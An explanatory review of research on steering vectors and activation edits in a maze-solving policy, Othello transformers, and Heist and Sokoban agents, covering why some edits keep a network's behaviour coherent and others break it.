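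Mini and colleagues prefer a different hypothesis: the network tracks the priority of going to the top right, and the vector raises that priority. Turner uses "want" as broadly as "motivation", so by his definition the top-right vector makes the mouse want to reach the corner even if the vector works by creating an illusion. He says he could imagine changing his mind about whether "want" is the right description.

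The evidence favours the view that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the mouse rather than making the mouse care less about it. A change in how much the mouse cares should work wherever the cheese is, but this edit fails when the cheese is a few squares from where it was when the vector was computed. In some mazes, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese have different effects. This is only weak evidence against the view, because even a vector that only hides the cheese is bound to misfire a little when the mouse is near it.

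The top-right vector is harder to judge because its free transfer between mazes would fit either a change in the mouse's priorities or a false belief about the corner, which is always in the same place. The mouse's behaviour at the top of the right-most column might help to decide. It should keep pushing against the wall if it believes a corridor begins there, but stop at the nearest open square if it only has a stronger preference for the corner. The extra upward moves at coefficients of 5 and 10 are compatible with either explanation.

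As with the cheese-tracking channels, the difference matters more for a capable agent than for the mouse, because an agent with a memory might well detect that the cheese had disappeared from the image.

### The value-editing conjecture

The cheese vector led Turner and his colleagues to conjecture that simple vector arithmetic can deeply change many of the model properties that matter for alignment, without retraining. They called this the algebraic value-editing conjecture. For example, one could run a language model on prompts that invite nice and not-nice answers, take the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and add it to later forward passes.

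Turner explains the hope with an analogy. If you recorded someone's brain activity while they watched television and smelled a donut, subtracted a recording made without the donut, and added the difference to their brain activity at work, they would want a donut. The two situations wouldn't have to differ much. If one made a person only slightly less opposed to being nice, adding a large multiple of the difference might still make them nice. If n such vectors combined cleanly, turning each on or off would give 2ⁿ configurations, and choosing among five strengths for each would give 5ⁿ. With ten vectors, that is 1,024 or nearly ten million configurations.

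He was less confident than this suggests. He initially put the probability that the method could quickly remove or modify values in language models at 60%. On 4 March 2023, after several other vectors had failed in the maze, he lowered it to 35%, and five days later he raised it to 65% because of new results and related work. The team also considered whether one could simply subtract deception from a model, and wrote "Probably not", followed by "But maybe."

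Three readers who answered Turner's questions put the chance that at least one vector would work in a language model at 85%, 90% and 95%, but the chance that a truth-telling vector would work at only 50%, 10% and 25%. The first reader thought that some vectors could probably make a model write less fiction or fewer conspiracy theories, but doubted that these would make it more truthful when other factors favored a false statement.

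Researchers have since used steering vectors to change how honest, harmless or likely to refuse language models are. But according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), work up to 2025 had already dampened the early optimism by showing that the effect varies substantially with the concept, prompt, dataset and layer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often changes others, though usually in predictable ways.

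## Why some edits break a network's computation and others do not

After his steering vectors worked, Turner listed several reasons why they should have failed. The network had not been trained on such sums of activations, so he asked why adding the vectors did not "break all kinds of internal computations". The network is also highly nonlinear, yet the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly when the top-right vector was multiplied by ten. He would also have expected information about going to the corner to be mixed with information about the walls.

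One commenter had studied model editing in the hope of retargeting a network's search, but stopped because the edits were finicky and internal computations kept breaking down. The maze results made them consider trying again.

An edit can fail in at least four ways. It can push activations outside the range that later layers can handle, or leave other copies of the goal in place. It can also change activations that carry the right information but have little influence, or disturb information that other computations need. (Heuristics tied to the old goal, as in the A* example, are a further problem, which even a perfectly clean edit would face.)

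### How a ReLU responds to a large edit

Another commenter pointed out that a nonlinear function can still have nearly linear parts. A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If an edit is so small that no ReLU in the later layers switches on or off, and every pooling step still keeps the same entries, the network's raw outputs change in proportion to the edit, and the effects of two such edits add up. Once some units switch, a different linear rule applies, and the old one no longer predicts the edit's effect.

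Suppose, for example, that a network scores the move "left" as

ReLU(G − 6W),

where G is the strength of the goal signal on the left, and W is 1 if a wall is in the way and 0 otherwise. "Up" always scores 1, and the agent takes the move with the higher score. On ordinary inputs, G is about 2.

| G | Left, no wall | Left, wall | Up | Move at a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | up |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 | up |
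| 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1 | up |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 | left, into the wall |

Setting G to 5.5, nearly three times its normal value, does no harm. At 10, the goal signal outweighs the wall's weight of 6, and the agent walks into the wall. Training did not make that weight larger because 6 was enough for every situation in training.

Tests with smaller edits can also miss the failure. At a wall, the agent behaves the same for every G below 7, so a researcher who tested values up to 6 would see no sign that larger ones cause problems. How large an edit can safely be depends on the margins that training happened to leave, and an activation's normal size is only a rough guide to them.

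The maze results fit this explanation. The mouse still navigates with edits at nine or ten times their normal strength but breaks down with the top-right vector at twenty times its normal strength. Nobody has identified the units that switch on or off between those strengths, so the explanation is still a conjecture for this network. The commenter who raised it also speculated that networks learn linear representations together with conditions for switching between them, and that an excessive edit puts the network in a region where none of these representations applies.

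A ReLU can also prevent an edit from having any effect. At a wall, lowering G from 2 to 0 leaves the score for "left" at zero. Something similar might explain why the cheese vector works when Turner subtracts it but has little effect when he adds it. A third commenter observed that this asymmetry and the breakdown at high strengths are both signs that the later layers respond nonlinearly.

### Edits that produce unnatural internal states

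Edited activations can be unnatural even if every number is of normal size. The set of internal states that a network produces on ordinary inputs is often called its manifold, and an edit can combine familiar values into a state outside it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this is almost unavoidable when researchers copy some activations from one input to another.

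Their simplest case has two activations, and the natural states fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred on (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Every such swap stays inside only if the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The resampling experiment in the maze is a swap of this kind, because the copied values and the remaining ones may not occur together in any single maze.

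Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of edit, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones, even where the edits had the intended effect on behaviour. The first adds the average difference between the activations for two classes of input, much like a steering vector. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activations hold a variable, then swaps the values along those directions.

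An unnatural state does no harm if what is unusual about it does not affect the later layers. For example, if later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing that activation from 0.5 to 3 does not change the output. The danger comes from units that are inactive on every natural input but become active after the edit. Grant and colleagues call these hidden pathways and give an example small enough to check by hand.

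Their network distinguishes two classes, A and B, using four activations (a, b, c, d). Three units read them:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5),
unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5),
unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d).

If the three units add up to more than zero, the network's answer is A. The edit is meant to change the answer from B to A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

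| Input | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

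The edit succeeds in both cases, but in the first it succeeds only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had worked through the network's normal way of recognising A.

To confirm this diagnosis, Grant and colleagues move the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, and the network no longer classifies them as A. This does not cleanly confirm the diagnosis, because the check also undoes the edit in the second case, which had worked through unit 1, a unit that natural A inputs also use. In both cases the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A states, and the network does not classify that point as A.

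An edit can also cause damage that appears only in some contexts. Suppose the network in the example has a third possible answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the edit, the network answers A to the first B input if the context signal is at most 0.75, and C if it is higher. Without the edit, it would answer C only if the signal exceeded 1.25. Tests in one set of contexts can therefore miss the damage, and Grant and colleagues concede that nobody can test all possible contexts. They recommend reporting how unnatural the edited states are and testing the same edit in varied contexts. Mini and colleagues did vary the context, trying their four illustrated edits in fourteen other mazes.

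Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural ones with the same values of the relevant variables. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, using only the penalty reduced a measure of the mismatch between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way.

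Grant and colleagues then applied the learned swaps to classes outside those used to learn them. Larger mismatches during training went with lower accuracy on these classes, and accounted for 73% of the variation in it. This is fairly direct evidence that edits creating unnatural states are less reliable in new situations, though it comes from small networks on synthetic data. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful mismatches, and the researchers have no general method for telling them apart.

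### When a straight line is the wrong path

Steering vectors move activations in a straight line, but the natural states may lie along a curve. If those states form a ring of radius 1, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is well inside the ring. Several works from 2026 study what happens when an edit leaves the curve.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model between two sets of predictions with means of 300 and 700, each close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. When a steering vector brought the mean to 500, the predictions spread much too widely. Moving the activations along the curve of natural states also brought the mean to 500, but kept roughly the right spread.

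*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature directly by placing two artificial classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. Straight-line steering failed badly above a certain curvature, and at any given curvature, stronger edits strayed further from the natural states. A method that followed the curve remained stable. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with two other methods, one that derives its path from natural activations and one that derives it from natural outputs. The geometries of these two methods resembled each other much more than either resembled flat space, so a path through natural activations should also produce more natural behaviour at the points in between.

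The maze network's record of the cheese's position is curved in this sense. Channel 55 has a patch of positive values wherever the cheese is. The average of the activations for cheese on the left and cheese on the right has two faint patches and nothing in the middle. A steering vector from one position to the other would therefore pass through states that no maze with a single piece of cheese produces. Clamping avoids this because the researcher puts a positive value directly at the target.

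### Other copies of the goal

An edit can leave every activation within its normal range and still fail because other parts of the network still represent the old goal. Clamping one position in channel 55 leaves the signal for the real cheese in place, both in that channel and in the ten others. If all eleven channels were 0.6 at the real cheese and the later layers added them up, the real cheese would get 6.6 and the target 5.5. Setting all eleven to +1.0 at the target would raise the target's total to 11.

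This could help explain why the eleven-channel edit works better than the larger edit to one channel. But the same sum gives 16.1 for the seven-channel edit at +2.3, which worked less well than the eleven-channel edit. Mini and colleagues made these comparisons in mazes without cheese, where the edit had no competing signal to overcome. The later layers evidently don't add up the channels with equal weights.

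Conflicting copies of the cheese's location could have seriously damaged the mouse's ability to navigate, beyond weakening the edit. In their earlier write-up, Mini and colleagues describe how this could have happened if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top-right corner was, and channel 55 had then indicated cheese on the left while channel 88 indicated cheese on the right. The channels instead seem to feed computations that each favour some destination, so when they conflict, the mouse usually still goes to one destination or another.

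Researchers who study language models have found that later layers can also compensate for an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a toy network whose output is

y = x + f(x, u).

Here u is the input and x is a component that normally equals u. The backup f is zero when x equals u, and equals u otherwise. With an input of 3, x is 3, the backup is 0 and the output is 3. If a researcher sets x to zero, the backup becomes 3 and the output is still 3. The researcher might then conclude that x did nothing, although it normally produces the entire output.

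Retargeting means setting x to a new value instead of zero. If the researcher wants an output of 7 and sets x to 7, the backup still supplies the old 3, so the output is 10. A backup like this would leave the network with a blend of the old goal and the new one. Real backups may work differently, since the toy network is only meant to describe what happens after a component is removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They found self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing head, in several families and sizes of model and over the full range of training text. The later layers do not fully restore what the head contributed, and the repair varies a lot from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

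They identified two mechanisms. The first is LayerNorm, a step that rescales a model's activations to a standard overall size. In a simplified version that divides by the length of the vector, activations of 3 and 4 have length 5 and become 0.6 and 0.8. If an edit removes the 3, the 4 becomes 1 instead of 0.8, so the remaining signal grows. The second is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes. If the head contributes 5 and these neurons contribute −2, the total is 3. Without the head, the neurons have nothing to cancel, so the total falls to 0, a drop of 3 rather than 5.

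It is unclear how much of this carries over to the maze network. Its blocks consist of convolutions, pooling, ReLUs and additions, so the rescaling mechanism doesn't apply, but later channels could still cancel or replace a missing signal. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that the mouse was still drawn to the cheese after sixteen important channels were set to zero. This is not clear evidence that later channels compensated, because the remaining channels may already have been enough. The project's author also considers the test a poor one. Some of the important channels never come near zero on ordinary mazes (one ranges from about 20 to 55), so setting them to zero is an unnatural edit.

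A better test of self-repair would be to zero channel 55 and check whether the direction channels near the output change less than expected from the loss of its normal contribution. Nobody has reported doing this in the maze network.

### The comparison with Othello

Some people who replied to Turner compared his results with edits to networks that play Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data didn't include the rules or describe the board, and the training didn't reward winning. After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

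Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict what was on each tile. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7% of tiles. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then checked whether the network's predicted moves became legal on the altered board.

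They expected an edit at a single layer to fail because later layers would take in board information that the edit had not changed. So they edited the activations at one layer, ran the next layer, which partly undid the change, then edited again, and repeated this through the last layer. In the maze-solving network, an edit at one layer was enough.

The difference in architecture is a plausible reason. The Othello network has a separate set of activations for each move in the game so far, and Li and colleagues edited only those for the latest move. Attention heads in later layers can still read the unedited activations for earlier moves. In the maze network, everything after the edited layer depends on that layer's 32,768 activations, so the old goal can survive only in activations there that the edit leaves unchanged. Turner was surprised that his edits worked in a network without a persistent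 residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer adds to, but the simpler structure probably helped in this respect.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found a much simpler edit in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of activations, was right about at most 75% of tiles when labelling discs as black or white, but 99.6% when labelling them as the current player's or the opponent's. The network records whose disc is on a tile, and the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move.

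To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a vector pointing from "yours" to "mine" to the network's activations at every layer. They tested this on 1,000 positions and counted an error whenever the network predicted a move that was illegal on the altered board or missed one that was legal. Without an edit, the network made 2.72 errors per position. Adding the vector reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated method. When the edit removed a disc instead of flipping it, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

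One commenter took these results and Turner's as evidence that small and medium-sized networks represent features roughly linearly, each as a direction in the activations. An edit along one direction would then change one feature without changing the others. The commenter added that some early evidence for this idea had come from convolutional networks without residual streams, so the maze network's design was no reason to doubt it.

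The Othello results support the idea more strongly than the maze results, because the rules determine exactly which moves should follow from an edited board. Edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can still work when its internal state is very unusual. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, which suggests that the original network was not a special case.

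The network may have more than one way to choose moves, even though its representations are linear. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. The network may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where nearly every empty tile is a legal move. Their edits still worked in late positions, with about 0.11 errors each, so a second route to the same answer doesn't necessarily make an edit to the first fail.

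### Where information is found and where to edit

A probe can also find information that the network does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller Othello networks, including a one-layer network that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from that layer's activations about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. But editing this board representation did not change the network's moves as expected. Similar edits to a four-layer network worked nearly as well as in the original eight-layer network.

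Researchers often check whether they have found where a network produces a behaviour by editing that location and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This is reasonable, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the edited component is necessary for the behaviour, or whether editing elsewhere would have worked better. The paper studied facts in language models and found surprising differences between where facts seem to be stored and where edits work.

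In the maze-solving network, channel 55 is not the only route for information about the cheese, and editing it has a weaker effect than moving the cheese in the image. Nobody has tested whether the channels that track the cheese most closely are also the most effective to edit.

The maze researchers also chose their layer because the cheese vector worked there, and looked for cheese-tracking channels only afterwards. Their results therefore don't show whether someone who started by looking for such channels would have picked the right layer. Earlier layers, where the vector failed, might well have them too.

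A successful edit can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how changing activations along a single direction can produce exactly the expected behaviour without affecting the mechanism that normally causes it. The direction must combine two components. One correlates with the feature but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on ordinary inputs but affects the output if pushed to an unusual value.

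Suppose a network has two activations, x and y. On ordinary inputs, x is +1 if the cheese is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, but the later layers ignore x. The network goes left if y is 1, but y is normally 0 and another part of the network makes the choice. A researcher finds that the diagonal direction (1, 1) distinguishes the two cases, because of x. They then take the activations for cheese on the right, (−1, 0), and replace the component along the diagonal with the one from the activations for cheese on the left, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Since y is now 1, the network goes left, and the researcher seems to have found the direction that represents the cheese.

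The same problem can arise when researchers swap several directions at once, and a large network probably has many weakly active directions that could contribute to it. Grant and colleagues point out that pushing a dormant direction to an unusual value produces an unnatural internal state by definition, so checking for unnatural states should help catch the illusion.

This illusion probably does not fully explain the maze results. Zeroing channel 55 weakened the cheese's influence on the mouse's route on ordinary inputs, so the later layers do use the channel. Resampling, which used values produced by real mazes, also redirected the mouse. The evidence is weaker for clamping to +5.5, because that value could affect the output partly through units that never respond to real cheese, and the mouse's route alone would not reveal this.

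### When the goal shares activations with other information

An edit to the goal may also change information that the network needs for something else. Suppose one activation is a = G + W and another is b = W, where G is a goal signal and W is a wall signal. Later layers can read the wall signal from b and recover the goal signal as a − b. Raising b by 1 raises the wall signal and lowers the goal signal, but raising a by 1 raises only the goal signal. Someone who knows this can edit the goal without affecting the wall signal by changing a alone, even though a also responds to walls.

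Computing a steering vector finds this direction automatically, because the activations for two inputs that differ only in G differ only in a. The method fails if the network multiplies the signals. If a = G × W, raising G from 0 to 2 raises a by 2 where W is 1 but doesn't change it where W is 0, so a vector computed where W is 1 would be wrong where W is 0.

This partly answers Turner's question about walls. A cheese vector still works in a maze with different walls, which would be surprising if the network multiplied the two signals at this layer. But the separation may be incomplete, since resampling the cheese-tracking channels changed some of the mouse's decisions even when the cheese stayed in the same place.

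The maze was a favourable case, because training gave the network only one kind of object to pursue. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent with several targets and found shared channels rather than specialised ones.

### Why the maze network tolerated the edits

The best-supported explanation is that the edits resemble signals the network already uses. Subtracting the cheese vector often has nearly the same effect as removing the cheese, and resampling uses values from a real maze. Random changes of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the network is not simply robust to any disturbance. These tests make it likely that the later layers process at least the milder edits much as they would a real change in the maze.

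"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" doesn't explain why setting a single activation to +5.5 works so well when real cheese produces only about 0.6. One possibility is that a later convolution adds up a small patch of the channel. If real cheese produced 0.6 at all nine positions of a 3×3 patch, the sum would be 5.4, almost the same as for a single 5.5. This is a guess, but a researcher could easily test it by spreading the same total over a patch around the target and checking whether the mouse responds the same way.

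A second explanation is that convolution keeps the edit local. Each convolution passes information only one position further, so after two more convolutions, an edit to one position can affect at most 25 of the 256 positions. Meanwhile, the network can process corridors elsewhere in the maze without interference.

This protection can't last until the end of the network. The third IMPALA block halves the size of the grid, so each step there covers twice the distance, and by the last convolution an edit near the centre can affect the whole grid. The effect must spread to influence a distant mouse, because the direction channels near the output are active only around the mouse. The architecture keeps an edit's early effects local, but the idea that this helps keep the policy coherent is a conjecture. The control with random numbers can't settle the question, because it disturbed the whole layer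 at once.

Another factor is that information about walls travels largely in other channels. Clamping the eleven cheese-tracking channels leaves the other 117 untouched, and zeroing channel 55 had no visible effect on navigation. Redundancy may be as important as this separation. In the resampling experiment, swapping eleven randomly chosen channels hardly changed the mouse's behaviour on average, so the mouse could evidently navigate without any wall information those channels carried. The redundancy that protects the old goal against an edit may also protect the mouse's ability to navigate.

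But nobody has mapped which channels the network uses to represent walls, so this explanation too is only partly tested. It also explains the steering vectors less well, because they can change any of the 128 channels. Whether those edits work probably depends more on how close they are to a natural difference between two mazes.

The maze may hide some of the damage. In most corridors only one move makes sense, so the score for that move can change a lot before the mouse acts differently. If the mouse walks into a wall, it stays in place and can try again at the next time step. The network also has no memory, so one bad forward pass does not corrupt the next. A mouse with a partly broken policy could therefore still reach the target and look competent. Recording how often the edited mouse bumps into walls, as well as where it ends up, would reveal some of this damage.

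## Edits in other maze and puzzle agents

The maze network may have been easy to edit because it had only one kind of target and no memory. Later studies have edited agents that choose among several objects or form a plan before they move, as well as networks that read a maze as text. Most of these edits leave the network competent, but only some change where the agent is trying to go. Others change the route to the same place, or the network's record of which squares connect.

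### An agent that collects keys in order

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town extends the maze experiments to Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent needs up to three keys to reach a gem. The keys open matching locks, and the agent has to collect the blue one first, then the green, then the red. Its network is similar to the maze network but smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. The agent could not learn from the usual few hundred fixed levels, so the researchers trained it on an unlimited number of new ones, and it mastered the game after about 800 million steps.

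They then put the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key 93% of the time. The order had evidently become a habit that no longer depended on the locks.

To see how the network represents its current target, the researchers recorded a single walk through a T-shaped maze and swapped the object at the end of the maze at every step. In the maze network, particular channels track the cheese. In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels, rather than separate channels tracking each key. As the agent walked, a channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for every object, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer.

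A channel might look shared only because it mixes several features. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders on these two layers, which could have learned a separate feature for each key. Instead, the learned features, like the channels, responded to several objects at different levels.

### Adding the same number to a whole layer

If the level of activation marks the target, shifting the level might change the target. The researchers added one number to every activation in a layer, at every position and in every channel, and let the agent loose in the cross-shaped maze:

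| Layer | Number added | Object | How often the agent went for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem | 12.2% |

The agent could still find its way through the maze, although at the most extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. The gem was hardest to select, with a best rate of 3% in conv4a and 50% in conv1a, the first layer. The researchers think an edit this early can bypass the learned order because the network has not yet combined its information about the objects.

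Steering vectors like those in the maze study, which push an agent towards or away from a particular object, worked far less well than the offset. This may be because such a vector depends on where the objects were when the researchers computed it, as the cheese vector did, while an offset is the same everywhere.

The offset therefore comes closer to selecting a kind of object, rather than a place, than any edit to the cheese-seeking mouse. However, the objects' positions varied within the arms of the cross. If the green key always stayed in the same arm, an edit that made the agent prefer that direction would produce the same 94%. Shuffling the keys between arms would rule this out, and the researchers did shuffle them in a later test of a different edit.

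The offset is also hard to use because nobody can predict which value will select which object. Selecting the red key, for example, requires a negative value in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a. Someone who wanted a particular target would have to try many values to find one that works.

### Setting regions to zero

The researchers found out why the level matters by following the activations through whole episodes. Activations are strongly negative in parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it jump to nearly zero. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of one episode to −0.8 at the end.

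A positive offset therefore makes the layer resemble a later stage of the game. Channel 18 rose by 11.8 in total, so if the three keys contributed equally, each would raise it by about 3.9. An offset of +4.8 is roughly enough to make it look as if the agent already had the blue key, and the next key is green. This is only a rough check, since other channels may change by different amounts. It also doesn't explain why a negative offset selects the red key, which the researchers find puzzling too.

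If this account is right, the offset changes the agent's target but not its rule for choosing targets. The agent still goes for the next key in the usual order, but it tracks its progress incorrectly. This is closer to a false belief than to the new goal that Wentworth wants to install.

As a more direct test, the researchers clamped activations to zero in three of the cross's four arms. The corridors stayed open, but the agent went to the fourth arm in every trial. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, so the edit's effect depends on location, not on the objects there. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

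This is the best-supported edit in the study, because zero is a normal value for a region with nothing left to collect. It resembles subtracting the cheese vector, which makes the later layers treat a place as empty. But this edit selects a target only by ruling out all the others, so the experimenter has to know where every other object is.

The researchers also clamped single positions in a channel, as in the edit to channel 55. This could attract the agent to a particular object, and different values in the same channel attracted it to different objects. But most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal values, so the researchers treat these results as information about what the weights can respond to, not about how the network normally picks a target.

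Some of the maze network's structure reappears here. Linear probes identified the current target object with 99.3% accuracy in conv3a, but only 76.8% in the second of the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions. Probes for the direction of the next move were most accurate in that later layer, at 67.3%. As with the mouse, the network seems to compute a destination first and convert it into a direction nearer the output. Most of the findings come from one saved version of the network. The pattern of negative regions also appeared at other points in training, but the roles of individual channels changed.

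### Finding the plan in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead. Two 2025 studies examined DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) networks, which are convolutional and have a memory. A three-layer DRC network runs all its layers three times before each move, using the same weights each time, and carries activations over to the next move. Vendrov had argued that recursion favours search only in networks that can reuse their weights like this, so search is more plausible here than in the maze network.

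Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for a plan in the network's activations. Each position in this network's grids corresponds to one square of the board. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never, and each probe used only the 32 activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network must have already computed much of the answer.

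When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. The arrows become more accurate if the agent has to stand still for a few steps before it acts. In some levels, an obvious first push would block a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three when it was fourteen squares long. One would expect this if the plan has to spread back along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

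### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the network acts on them. A probe has a list of weights w for each of its five answers, and an answer's score is the weighted sum of the activations g at the square. The edit adds one answer's weights w to g. This always raises the probe's score for that answer, but it changes the agent's behaviour only if the rest of the network uses the same information.

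They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by either kind of route. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The edit added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route, and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, Bush and colleagues used random vectors of similar length:

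| Edited layer | Walks the long route | Same, random vectors | Pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked better than one might expect. Their results for walking varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets, so some of them must have succeeded often. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. The result for boxes in the third layer is therefore the clearest evidence that the content of the edit matters, because the random vectors hardly ever worked there.

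Weak edits had too little effect, and Bush and colleagues think strong ones failed because they produced off-distribution activations. Editing more squares of the long route made weak edits more successful and strong edits less successful. Leaving the short route unedited also made the edits less successful, especially the ones that changed where the agent walked.

An edit can also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. When they wrote in the step the agent would have planned with more time, such as entering the corridor or pushing the first box out of the way, it solved levels it otherwise failed. Success depended heavily on which layer they edited. In the second layer, editing the agent's own path was very successful, while editing the box's path was no better than adding random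 vectors. In the third layer, editing the box's path worked much better than editing the agent's.

None of these edits changed the agent's goal. Whichever way it went, it was still trying to push every box onto a target.

### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan in a similar network without probes by inspecting all 96 of its channels. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a certain direction, or in one of several directions. A few others record only the next move, and eight mostly mark the targets.

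Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains at most part of this difference, because the same erasure in 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

They then tried to make the agent take a different action at 10,000 moments in its games. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked about 99% of the time. This supports the labels given to those channels, but it is weak evidence about retargeting, since the channels sit just before the output and editing them is almost the same as choosing the move by hand. Editing the channels for the movement of boxes worked 86.3% of the time, and editing those for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time. The agent-movement edits worked less often partly because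 those channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Vectors from probes did worse on the same test, at 82.5% for boxes and only 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Bush and colleagues achieved 90% to 99% with their probes for the agent's path, but their test was very different. They used levels designed to have two good routes and repeated the edit at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues demanded a different move at arbitrary moments. The two teams also trained their networks separately.

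### How the network builds its routes

Because single channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could see how a route grows by looking at the weights between channels. Suppose a box is on the first of seven squares in a row and the target is on the seventh. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. At first, the channel for "box moves right" is active only at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target. In each round, one set of weights copies this activity one square to the right, and another copies it one square to the left. After one round, the channel is active at squares 1, 2, 5 and 6. After two rounds, it is active at all six squares and the route is complete.

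Walls put negative values into the same channels. The weights that extend a route also spread these values back along it, which erases the part that leads into the wall and lets another route grow. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

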